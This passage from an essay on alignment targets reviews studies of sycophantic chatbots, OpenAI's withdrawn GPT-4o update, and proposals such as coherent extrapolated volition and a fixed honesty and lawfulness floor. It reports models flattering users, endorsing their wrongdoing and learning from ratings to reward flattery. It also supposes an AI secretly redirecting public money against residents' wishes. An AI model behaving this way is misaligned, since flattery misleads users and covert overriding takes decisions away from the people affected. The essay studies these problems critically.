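Preferring simple theories has served physics very well, which may seem to count against this argument, because a physicist could also put two errors into a theory so that they cancel out. But physicists mainly need correct predictions, and the theory would predict the same things with or without the errors. A system that acts on the official's preferences needs more than correct predictions, because it will help her get rich if it accepts the first row and help her get rid of her money if it accepts the second. *Preferences as an (instinctive)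 stance* draws the same distinction between ascribing preferences to people to predict them and doing so to satisfy them.

People nevertheless work out one another's preferences every day. Someone who sees the official wince as she pockets an envelope may reasonably infer that she is ashamed. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, people assume that few want to be poor and that regret is often a sign of error. The result is therefore compatible with knowing what the official wants, but it shows that an AI system can't learn this from her behaviour without such assumptions.

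Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might help show what she wants. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he seems so confident. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what each part of it stood for could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

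A common assumption is that people are roughly rational and so choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the perverse official. But it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the system learns the mistake as a preference. It would infer that an official who takes bribes every month against her better judgement thinks bribes are worth having. Training on human ratings relies on a similar assumption, that people tend to prefer the better answer. If they consistently prefer the answer that takes their side, the reward model will learn to score answers higher for taking their side.

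### Models that take the user's side

An AI system is sycophantic if it tends to agree with or affirm its user more than the case warrants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

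| Requests | People endorsed the action | Models endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general questions asking for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 posts on the website Reddit whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or otherwise problematic actions | – | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues write in their summary that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but their detailed results suggest that this means 49 percentage points. On the general questions, people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the verdict went against the author.

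In one case, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o said leaving it there wasn't wrong, praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

The models differed widely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Google's Gemini endorsed the author in only 18% of the Reddit cases, compared with 76% for a model from DeepSeek and 79% for one from Qwen. That range suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal. The newest model the article names is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these figures don't show whether the models of 2026 are more or less sycophantic.

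Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, but participants were not told this. In a third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The table compares participants who received affirming responses with those who received critical ones.

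| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as coming from a person or an AI system | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

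The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may have come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chat, nobody checked who had been right in the original conflict. Some participants had probably behaved well, and affirmation would have moved them towards the correct view. But the sycophantic model would have supported them whether or not they deserved it, so its influence was a distortion even when the result was correct. However, the participants were judging their own conduct, not directly what is worth wanting.

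Kunda's account of motivated reasoning helps to explain why this works. A sycophantic chatbot can seem like the dispassionate observer while being very easy to persuade. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. The students in the motorcycle lawsuit became less biased when they had to list the weaknesses of their own case, whereas a sycophantic model leaves such weaknesses out.

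Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the models more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how far the replies changed participants' views of the dispute. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI system, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply influenced them.

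In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on users' preferences, but questions the comparison with people. Simanaitis, in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), quotes Meng's point that people are likely to be sycophantic too. Someone who asks a best friend about a quarrel may get much the same support as from a chatbot.

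Cheng and colleagues answer in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on what people use an AI system for. They chose the judgements of outsiders because users often treat these systems as neutral, and they got similar results with a different group of outsiders, paid online workers. They leave open whether friends would have been as sycophantic as the models. Even if friends would have been, the comparison with outsiders still matters for people who consult a chatbot to get an opinion from outside their circle.

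Meng also warns that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use. The experiment on tone suggests that developers could avoid some of this, since a reply can be friendly without agreeing with the user. A friendly tone may not help much, though, if what users enjoy is the agreement itself.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI learned how much users enjoy agreement in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

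OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 8 on the main score and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9.

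| Weight of main score | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Nobody's opinion of either answer has changed, but a moderate change in the weights makes flattery the better strategy for the model.

OpenAI's checks also failed. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so a liking for flattery could affect both.

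OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Although the company was explaining its own mistake, it had little reason to exaggerate the part its training methods played. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a stronger view from Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

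Developers may also choose flattery knowingly. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed that developers trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This failure would differ from OpenAI's because the developers would have known what they were rewarding.

Social media companies met a similar problem earlier, with likes and replies in place of ratings. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system picked for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The system favoured posts it predicted users would react to. Its picks contained more anger and more hostility towards users' political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it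 picked. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with.

A system that learns from people's choices can also change those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. In their terms, the system should instead treat the purchases as errors if they left people worse off by their original preferences. But it can do so only if it already has a good estimate of those preferences.

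### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had an AI model check the conversations for three dangers: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make her value judgements, or let Claude make decisions that ought to express her own values.

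Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

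The cases about value judgements come closest to judgements about what to want. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them and what they should do. In the severe cases, the model called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users valued in a relationship. Users seldom argued, but most had asked for a verdict, so the model was not simply imposing its judgements on them.

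The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All three kinds of risky conversation got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, partly because those signs often included regret. But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. A developer can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but may also end up rewarding harm that they miss.

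Training on ratings may not always make models worse. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 requests designed to bring out the risky behaviour, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of those 32 times. They then picked the best answers using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The share of risky answers among those picked changed little when there were more to pick from. So this preference model didn't strongly favour the risky behaviour that users had rated highly, but it didn't correct it either. The requests were artificial, and a preference model trained only on thumbs-up ratings might have done worse.

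The classifications also come from one company's model judging that company's products. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. The thumbs-up ratings applied to whole conversations, so users may have been approving of something other than the risky part.

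Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if her beliefs are false, or if her judgements or actions don't fit what she deeply values. This definition avoids making the AI system an authority on what is good. But the unrepentant official has valued money and deference for twenty years, so a chatbot that helped her plan the next bribe would not disempower her. The researchers excluded conversations with malicious users because they thought a model should not empower harmful aims. That is sensible, but it relies on a standard other than the user's own values.

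Their method would also miss someone whose values had slowly changed. They found no confirmed case in the main sample of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own, but they warn that there may have been some. They could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. If years of friendly advice about handsome squares had changed the official's idea of what a town is for, she would have no complaint and would probably give the advice a thumbs-up.

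## What AI systems should aim at if human wants are unreliable

A chatbot that learned only from the unrepentant official's approval would keep helping her take bribes. Its developers could instead make it follow what the majority wants, what people would want on reflection, or rules that nobody's wants can override. Each option avoids some distortions but allows others. Each also gives someone power over the system's aims, and that person's judgement may be distorted too.

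### Following the user or the majority

"Doing what the user wants" is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The official might instruct a system to plan a riverside square, intend to make the town livelier, and prefer whatever raises the price of her house. It may be in her interest to stay out of court, and she values honest surgeons. A system that follows her instructions does not correct the distortions in her judgement and adds to her power, though the council knows whom to blame.

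Her wants may also change as the system serves them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges to abstract values, with practical goals and a sense of identity in between. They review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. If a system suggests a square and the official accepts, she may like squares more the next time she asks, and the system will then have better evidence that she likes them.

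Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how systems influence people's preferences over time. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes shouldn't result from manipulation. This would catch slow corruption better than thumbs-up ratings do. But whoever decides which influences are acceptable gains power over what people come to want. Reflection can also fail, since an official who gradually becomes corrupt might endorse every step.

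Following the majority would limit what one selfish user can do, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most people share. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In some countries most adults think so, and a system that followed local opinion would tell parents there to hit their children. Following world opinion instead would mean overruling them, so somebody has to choose which majority the system follows.

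*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences may only move such choices elsewhere. Kazeev and Phan point out that, in practice, a system "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences its developer had the budget to sample.

### What humanity would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Fred's decision is box A. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to moral questions and to everyone alive. A system far more intelligent than any human would carry it out roughly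 as follows:

1. It models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. It acts on the agreement, and leaves people's options open where they diverge.

The improved versions could also replace the whole procedure with something they liked better. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a way of asking what humanity wants done, so he did not want the programmers' first attempt to bind anyone permanently.

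The second step addresses self-deception. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up that reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

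The official with the house by the river would be easy to correct in the same way, since she already thinks the town's good should decide the matter. But the unrepentant official has no wish to be different. More information might leave her just as greedy, as it might under Brandt's and Railton's theories. Yudkowsky's requirement that people mature together might help, because other people would argue with her. If it didn't, her greed would still have to pass the third step.

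Yudkowsky suggested that, in that step, a strong, consistent preference among 10% of people might outweigh a slight, muddled one among 60%. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if it predicted with 80% confidence that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. Before finishing the essay, however, he decided that these rules might make the starting procedure too hard to change and perhaps belonged in whatever came after it.

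Requiring agreement should remove most private greed, because an official's wish for bribes conflicts with what nearly everyone else wants from her, but it can't remove a distortion that everyone shares and would still have after reflection.

### Whose wants go in

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives equal weight to every living human. It leaves out other mammals because their improved versions might want very strange things. It argues that if people would care about animals on reflection, their volitions will protect animals anyway.

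The same argument would justify including only the people who build the system, since their volitions would include everyone else if they would want that on reflection. Arbital recognises this problem and appeals instead to fairness and to avoiding a fight. Living people can object if the builders leave them out, and "everyone alive" is a simple group to agree on. A commenter on the page doubts that it is simple enough. A rich person may want people weighted by their present influence, a traditionalist may want to include the dead, and a parent of many children may want to include future generations. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs.

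A procedure that includes everyone also includes people who don't care about others. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might permit anyone with a powerful enough computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the 80%. They might also vote to exclude the other 20%. He accepted that this could happen under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he did not trust himself to choose the rights correctly. He would allow at most an off switch, in the form of a "Last Judge" who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not edit it.

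Arbital adds a second check. The system would also work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, and give them a yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. If they said no, the system would start again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Acton was worried about that part of people, so this version responds to corruption by power more directly than the original. But the system would use this version only if the contributors first said no, and the check gives a veto to the people who built the system.

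Small details of the bargaining can matter enormously. Suppose people's improved versions negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the system picks one of them at random to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what happens if a few of them want to harm everybody else. Say that 99% would create a future worth 1 to the others, while 1% would create one worth −100. The expected value of the random draw to the majority is:

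0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would be slightly better off with a future worth nothing to them than with a starting point that gives everyone an equal chance. The cruel 1% could therefore demand everything in return for not hurting anyone, and the majority would do well to accept. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject that starting point, even though it had looked fair.

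Other critics doubt that people's wishes would agree enough for the procedure to work. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to the assumption that a coherent set of values lies beneath people's disagreements. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals.

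Arbital replies that CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything. If they all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If they seem to agree about nothing, the builders have probably chosen a poor way of extrapolating and should think again. The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second makes it hard for any result to count against the theory and invites builders to keep trying until they like the answer. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three attempts, and Arbital warns that after a dozen, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

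Nobody can now build an AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and Arbital advises against trying it with the first very capable system. CEV also doesn't justify today's chatbots overruling their users. Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept once it was explained, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests.

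### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want a standard that people can check today. In their proposal, an AI system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on that objective, and all four requirements together make up a "non-negotiable floor". Developers would test competence by results, such as whether a patient recovered, and accuracy by comparing the system's forecasts with what happened. They would test honesty by checking whether what the system tells people matches its internal estimates.

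Suppose the official wants approval for a lawful project. A bribe would succeed 90% of the time, a forged survey 80% and an honest application 60%. A system that weighed lawfulness against success might still choose the bribe if the project mattered enough. Under Kazeev and Phan's design, the system discards the bribe and the forgery before comparing options, then helps with the application. Refusal is always available, but it doesn't solve anyone's problem, so the system should refuse only when no other permitted option is left.

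Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because a system that aimed only at results would learn to tell useful lies. Overstating how well a treatment works may lead patients to follow it more faithfully, and exaggerating a risk may save someone from a hopeless business. The constraint would forbid these well-meant lies as well as flattery, which deceives people to win their approval.

In practice they accept some compromises. Their system would help write a persuasive sales pitch but would not invent a customer's testimonial, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking for a pitch. It would obey laws that require it to leave information out, such as the European right to be forgotten, and would disclose the omission where it could. If a government required it to assert something false, it could try refusing to discuss the subject. If even silence was illegal, its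 developer would have to comply or leave the country.

The floor would stop the system from helping with bribes, even in places where people regard bribery as normal. It would do much less about the square. Kazeev and Phan say their floor offers "an objectivity of means, not of ends", and they let the user's goal determine what counts as success. When people disagree about the goal and neither answer breaks the constraints, they think the system should present the range of reasonable views. A good system would therefore mention the clinic, describe the costs of the square accurately, and then plan the square if the official still wanted it.

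Critics may object that the floor is itself a cultural choice, a set of post-Enlightenment Western values. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence they give comes from within a tradition. But they argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popularity: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably. They say there is no such test for a society's views on gender roles or corruption, so a developer could only add up opinions.

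This reply is good for accuracy, because a vaccine works equally well in every culture. It is weaker for lawfulness, because someone who thinks loyalty to family should come before impersonal rules can agree that predictability is measurable and still ask why it should take priority. Kazeev and Phan answer that honesty and predictable rules help almost any set of goals to succeed. That may be true for a society as a whole, but not for the engineer with a cousin in the ministry, who does better without them.

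The floor also seems too low for some of the cases Kazeev and Phan use to support it. They object to systems that would endorse beating children, but by their own count such punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A system could describe the harm accurately, obey the law and still help a parent who wanted an obedient child regardless of that harm. To refuse, it would need a further rule about children's welfare. Kazeev and Phan allow safety rules against harmful but lawful requests, but those rules would have to prevent much of the harm that the floor permits. A cruel law raises the same difficulty if officials apply it predictably and to everyone.

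This proposal gives power to the people who write the tests. Kazeev and Phan note that public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already set much of the floor in practice, and they want developers to publish each version with reasons so that others can challenge it. A published version is much easier to inspect than a prediction about humanity's improved wishes.

### Standards that come from a role

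In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow the standards appropriate to its role, even when its user would prefer something else. They treat ratings as evidence about those standards. When a rater marks down a dangerous answer, her preference matters only because it helps the system learn what counts as harmless. According to Kazeev and Phan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate the standards.

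This approach suits the case of the official, whose bribes were hard to rule out under informed-desire theories. An assistant to a public official could follow norms that residents had helped to set, such as "don't help her hide payments" and "ask whether she owns property near the site". It wouldn't need to know what she would want after perfect reflection, or to decide whether a clinic is better than a square.

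Kazeev and Phan object that if the negotiators hold bad values, the procedure will legitimize those values. A defender could answer that the people a bad norm would hurt also take part in the negotiation and can refuse it. But refusing is harder for people who badly need an agreement. Jayamma had little to bargain with at the brick kiln, and might have accepted terms that a man in her place would have turned down. Young children can't negotiate at all. So the procedure limits self-interest well only when the parties are roughly equal, and its results otherwise mostly reflect existing differences in power.

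### Models of what people care about

Even an assistant with good norms works for a company that has its own goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a goal can change as it passes through institutions. A user wants to feel close to her friends. The platform counts her as a daily active user, its advertisers count the advertisements she sees, and investors look at the quarter's revenue. The goal can change in this way even when everyone does their job properly. The paper therefore calls for developers to align AI systems and institutions together.

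Proponents of "thick models of value" blame part of the problem on how systems record what people want. A ranking of options can show that someone put her career before her relationships, but not whether she did so out of ambition or under pressure from others. Thick models would also record her reasons and how her values fit together. If a user asked for help with his health, an assistant with such a model might learn that he wanted energy and enjoyment, and stop recommending whatever would add the most years to his life.

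A thick model is also supposed to distinguish values from addictions and passing fashions. It is meant to tell whether someone would endorse a change of mind on reflection or whether manipulation or outside pressure produced it. If it worked, it might detect how years of friendly advice had changed the official's idea of a town.

But it would need a standard for telling the two kinds of change apart. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that economists who "launder" preferences have to bring in an outside judgement about which choices were biased. Edelman and colleagues openly build such judgements into their own models, and compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The comparison is reassuring only if the limits are as uncontroversial as those of grammar. They suggest counting as a value whatever most people would recognise as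 a legitimate one, such as love or responsibility, but this would let through errors that most people share. They also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

The table shows how each kind of system would probably treat two requests from the official. These are inferences from the proposals, since nobody has built most of these systems.

| What the system follows | "Help me hide this bribe" | "Make the town livelier" | Who gains most power over its aims |
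|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Helps | Plans the square | The official |
| The majority | Refuses, if most people reject bribery | Plans what most people favour | Whoever chooses which people to count |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Almost certainly refuses | Leaves the choice to the town, unless people would agree on reflection | Whoever designs the extrapolation |
| The fixed floor | Refuses | Gives the case for the clinic, then plans the square | Whoever writes the tests |
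| Negotiated norms | Refuses | Asks whether she owns property nearby, if the norms require it | The stronger negotiators |
| Thick models of value | Probably refuses | Asks what she hopes a livelier town would achieve | Whoever defines a value |

Refusing the bribe turns out to be fairly easy. The proposals differ mainly over the second request, which involves no crime and no lie.

### Whether people can be trusted with powerful systems

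Some writers think that an AI system faithful to people would be dangerous because of its faithfulness. Kazeev and Phan argue that in a corrupt society, such a system would turn local excuses for corruption into polished advice and ready-made documents. A corrupt ruler might gain even more, because he would need far fewer people's consent if AI systems obediently did the work of his clerks and soldiers. Some clerks and soldiers stall, much as the human agents in the die-roll experiments refused requests to cheat more often than GPT-4 did.

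The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2018 that safety researchers should not start by assuming that humans are safe, because people's values developed in a world where nobody could have everything they wanted and may not hold up when powerful systems remove those limits. Dai also worries that even systems sincerely trying to help might in effect search for weak points in people's values as they look for what people enjoy most. They might find entertainment that nobody can resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In the leadership experiments, larger temptations went with more selfish choices, which fits the first worry, though participants stood to gain only a few dollars, much less than the power Dai has in mind.

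Many researchers think that if a very powerful AI system's values differed even slightly from ours, it would create a future that we would find worthless. In his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this fear to people, whose values also differ and might still differ after long reflection. If slight differences are so dangerous, people have reason to fear one another's values as well. One could also take this as a reason to doubt that slight differences are so dangerous, since most people would rather live in a stranger's idea of a good world than in no world at all.

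One objection to giving AI systems authority over human judgement is that they would still depend on it, because people decide what the systems should correct and how. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and that most used preferences as a substitute. Their sample stopped at 2024 and consisted of well-cited papers, so newer or less cited work may do better. Researchers have also begun to replace human raters with AI models, which Smart and colleagues fear could close off ways for people to contest the values a system learns.

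People would also struggle to tell a system that judges better than they do from one that has gone wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV system, look at the future it plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Stopping it might prevent moral progress, but if they had promised not to look, an error in the design might destroy them. Doubts about human judgement don't justify simply trusting the system, because humans with the same unreliable judgement built it.

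Even a system that judged correctly might have no right to decide. Suppose an AI system secretly moved the town's million pounds from the square to the clinic. If health is the better end, the town would be better off, but the residents could still complain that nobody had asked them and that they couldn't vote the system out. Having good norms doesn't give anyone the right to impose them, though Kazeev and Phan rightly point out that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, as when majorities have voted to exclude minorities.

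To test goals that people write for others, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligent system and wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to adopt theirs. He therefore looks for advice that each side would want the other to follow, and follows it himself. A rule against deceiving people does fairly well on this test, unlike a list of one's own moral convictions.

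The two sides share a fear that a few people will gain control with nobody able to stop them. They conflict directly when a system acts against people's wishes, but much less when it only declines to help. A system that won't hide the official's bribe leaves her free to hide it herself and the council free to investigate her, while one that moves the money takes the decision away from both. But refusal is a small power only while people have alternatives. If every official in the country depended on the same system, its refusals would work much like laws written by the company that trained it.

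### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It asks Claude to consider users' deeper goals and well-being as well as their immediate requests, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. It warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and says reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is close to an informed-desire theory, with the user's autonomy as a limit.

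The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the soldiers and employees whose refusal to cooperate has often stopped a would-be tyrant. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone gained it, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. But Claude should not resist legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when it disagrees. It may object and decline to take part, as long as it does not use deception or sabotage.

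OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that use its models, then the user's. The versions from late 2025 tell models not to flatter users, push them towards an opinion or treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. They also say that humanity should control how AI behaves, and that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine their part in civic life.

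Edelman and colleagues classify both Anthropic's earlier constitutional method and the Model Spec as "values-as-text", meaning values stated in ordinary language with no structure behind the words. They argue that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant repair. "Well-being" and "legitimate" are open to interpretation, and a model could learn a self-serving reading of either from its training. However, anyone can read a document written in ordinary language and complain if the company breaks it, which thick models don't yet allow.

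Both documents show that the companies see the danger in following users' wants too closely, but they don't show how the models behave. The companies also earn money from these models. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's usefulness is important to the company's commercial success, and that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with less commercial pressure. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says that, because of financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". They also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its method makes them value-aligned, which nobody had independently evaluated. If a reputation for good values helps to sell a product, the company benefits from that reputation even if it is undeserved.

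Commercial interest doesn't always favour flattery. Kazeev and Phan note that companies whose training rewards flattery later treat it as a defect, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update to GPT-4o. They hope that the problems caused by flattering systems will eventually create pressure for better ones. That could happen in medicine or engineering, where customers soon discover that advice was bad. It is less likely when people ask what they should want, since bad advice may leave them satisfied.

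The companies are therefore in much the same position as the official with the house by the river. A council would not let her write the rule on conflicts of interest, decide whether it applied to her, and change it when she liked. The companies' employees may sincerely believe they are thinking only of users, and their published rules may be good, but Anthropic and OpenAI can each revise their own documents. Even a promise that a model will refuse the company's own improper requests depends on the company continuing to train its models to refuse them.
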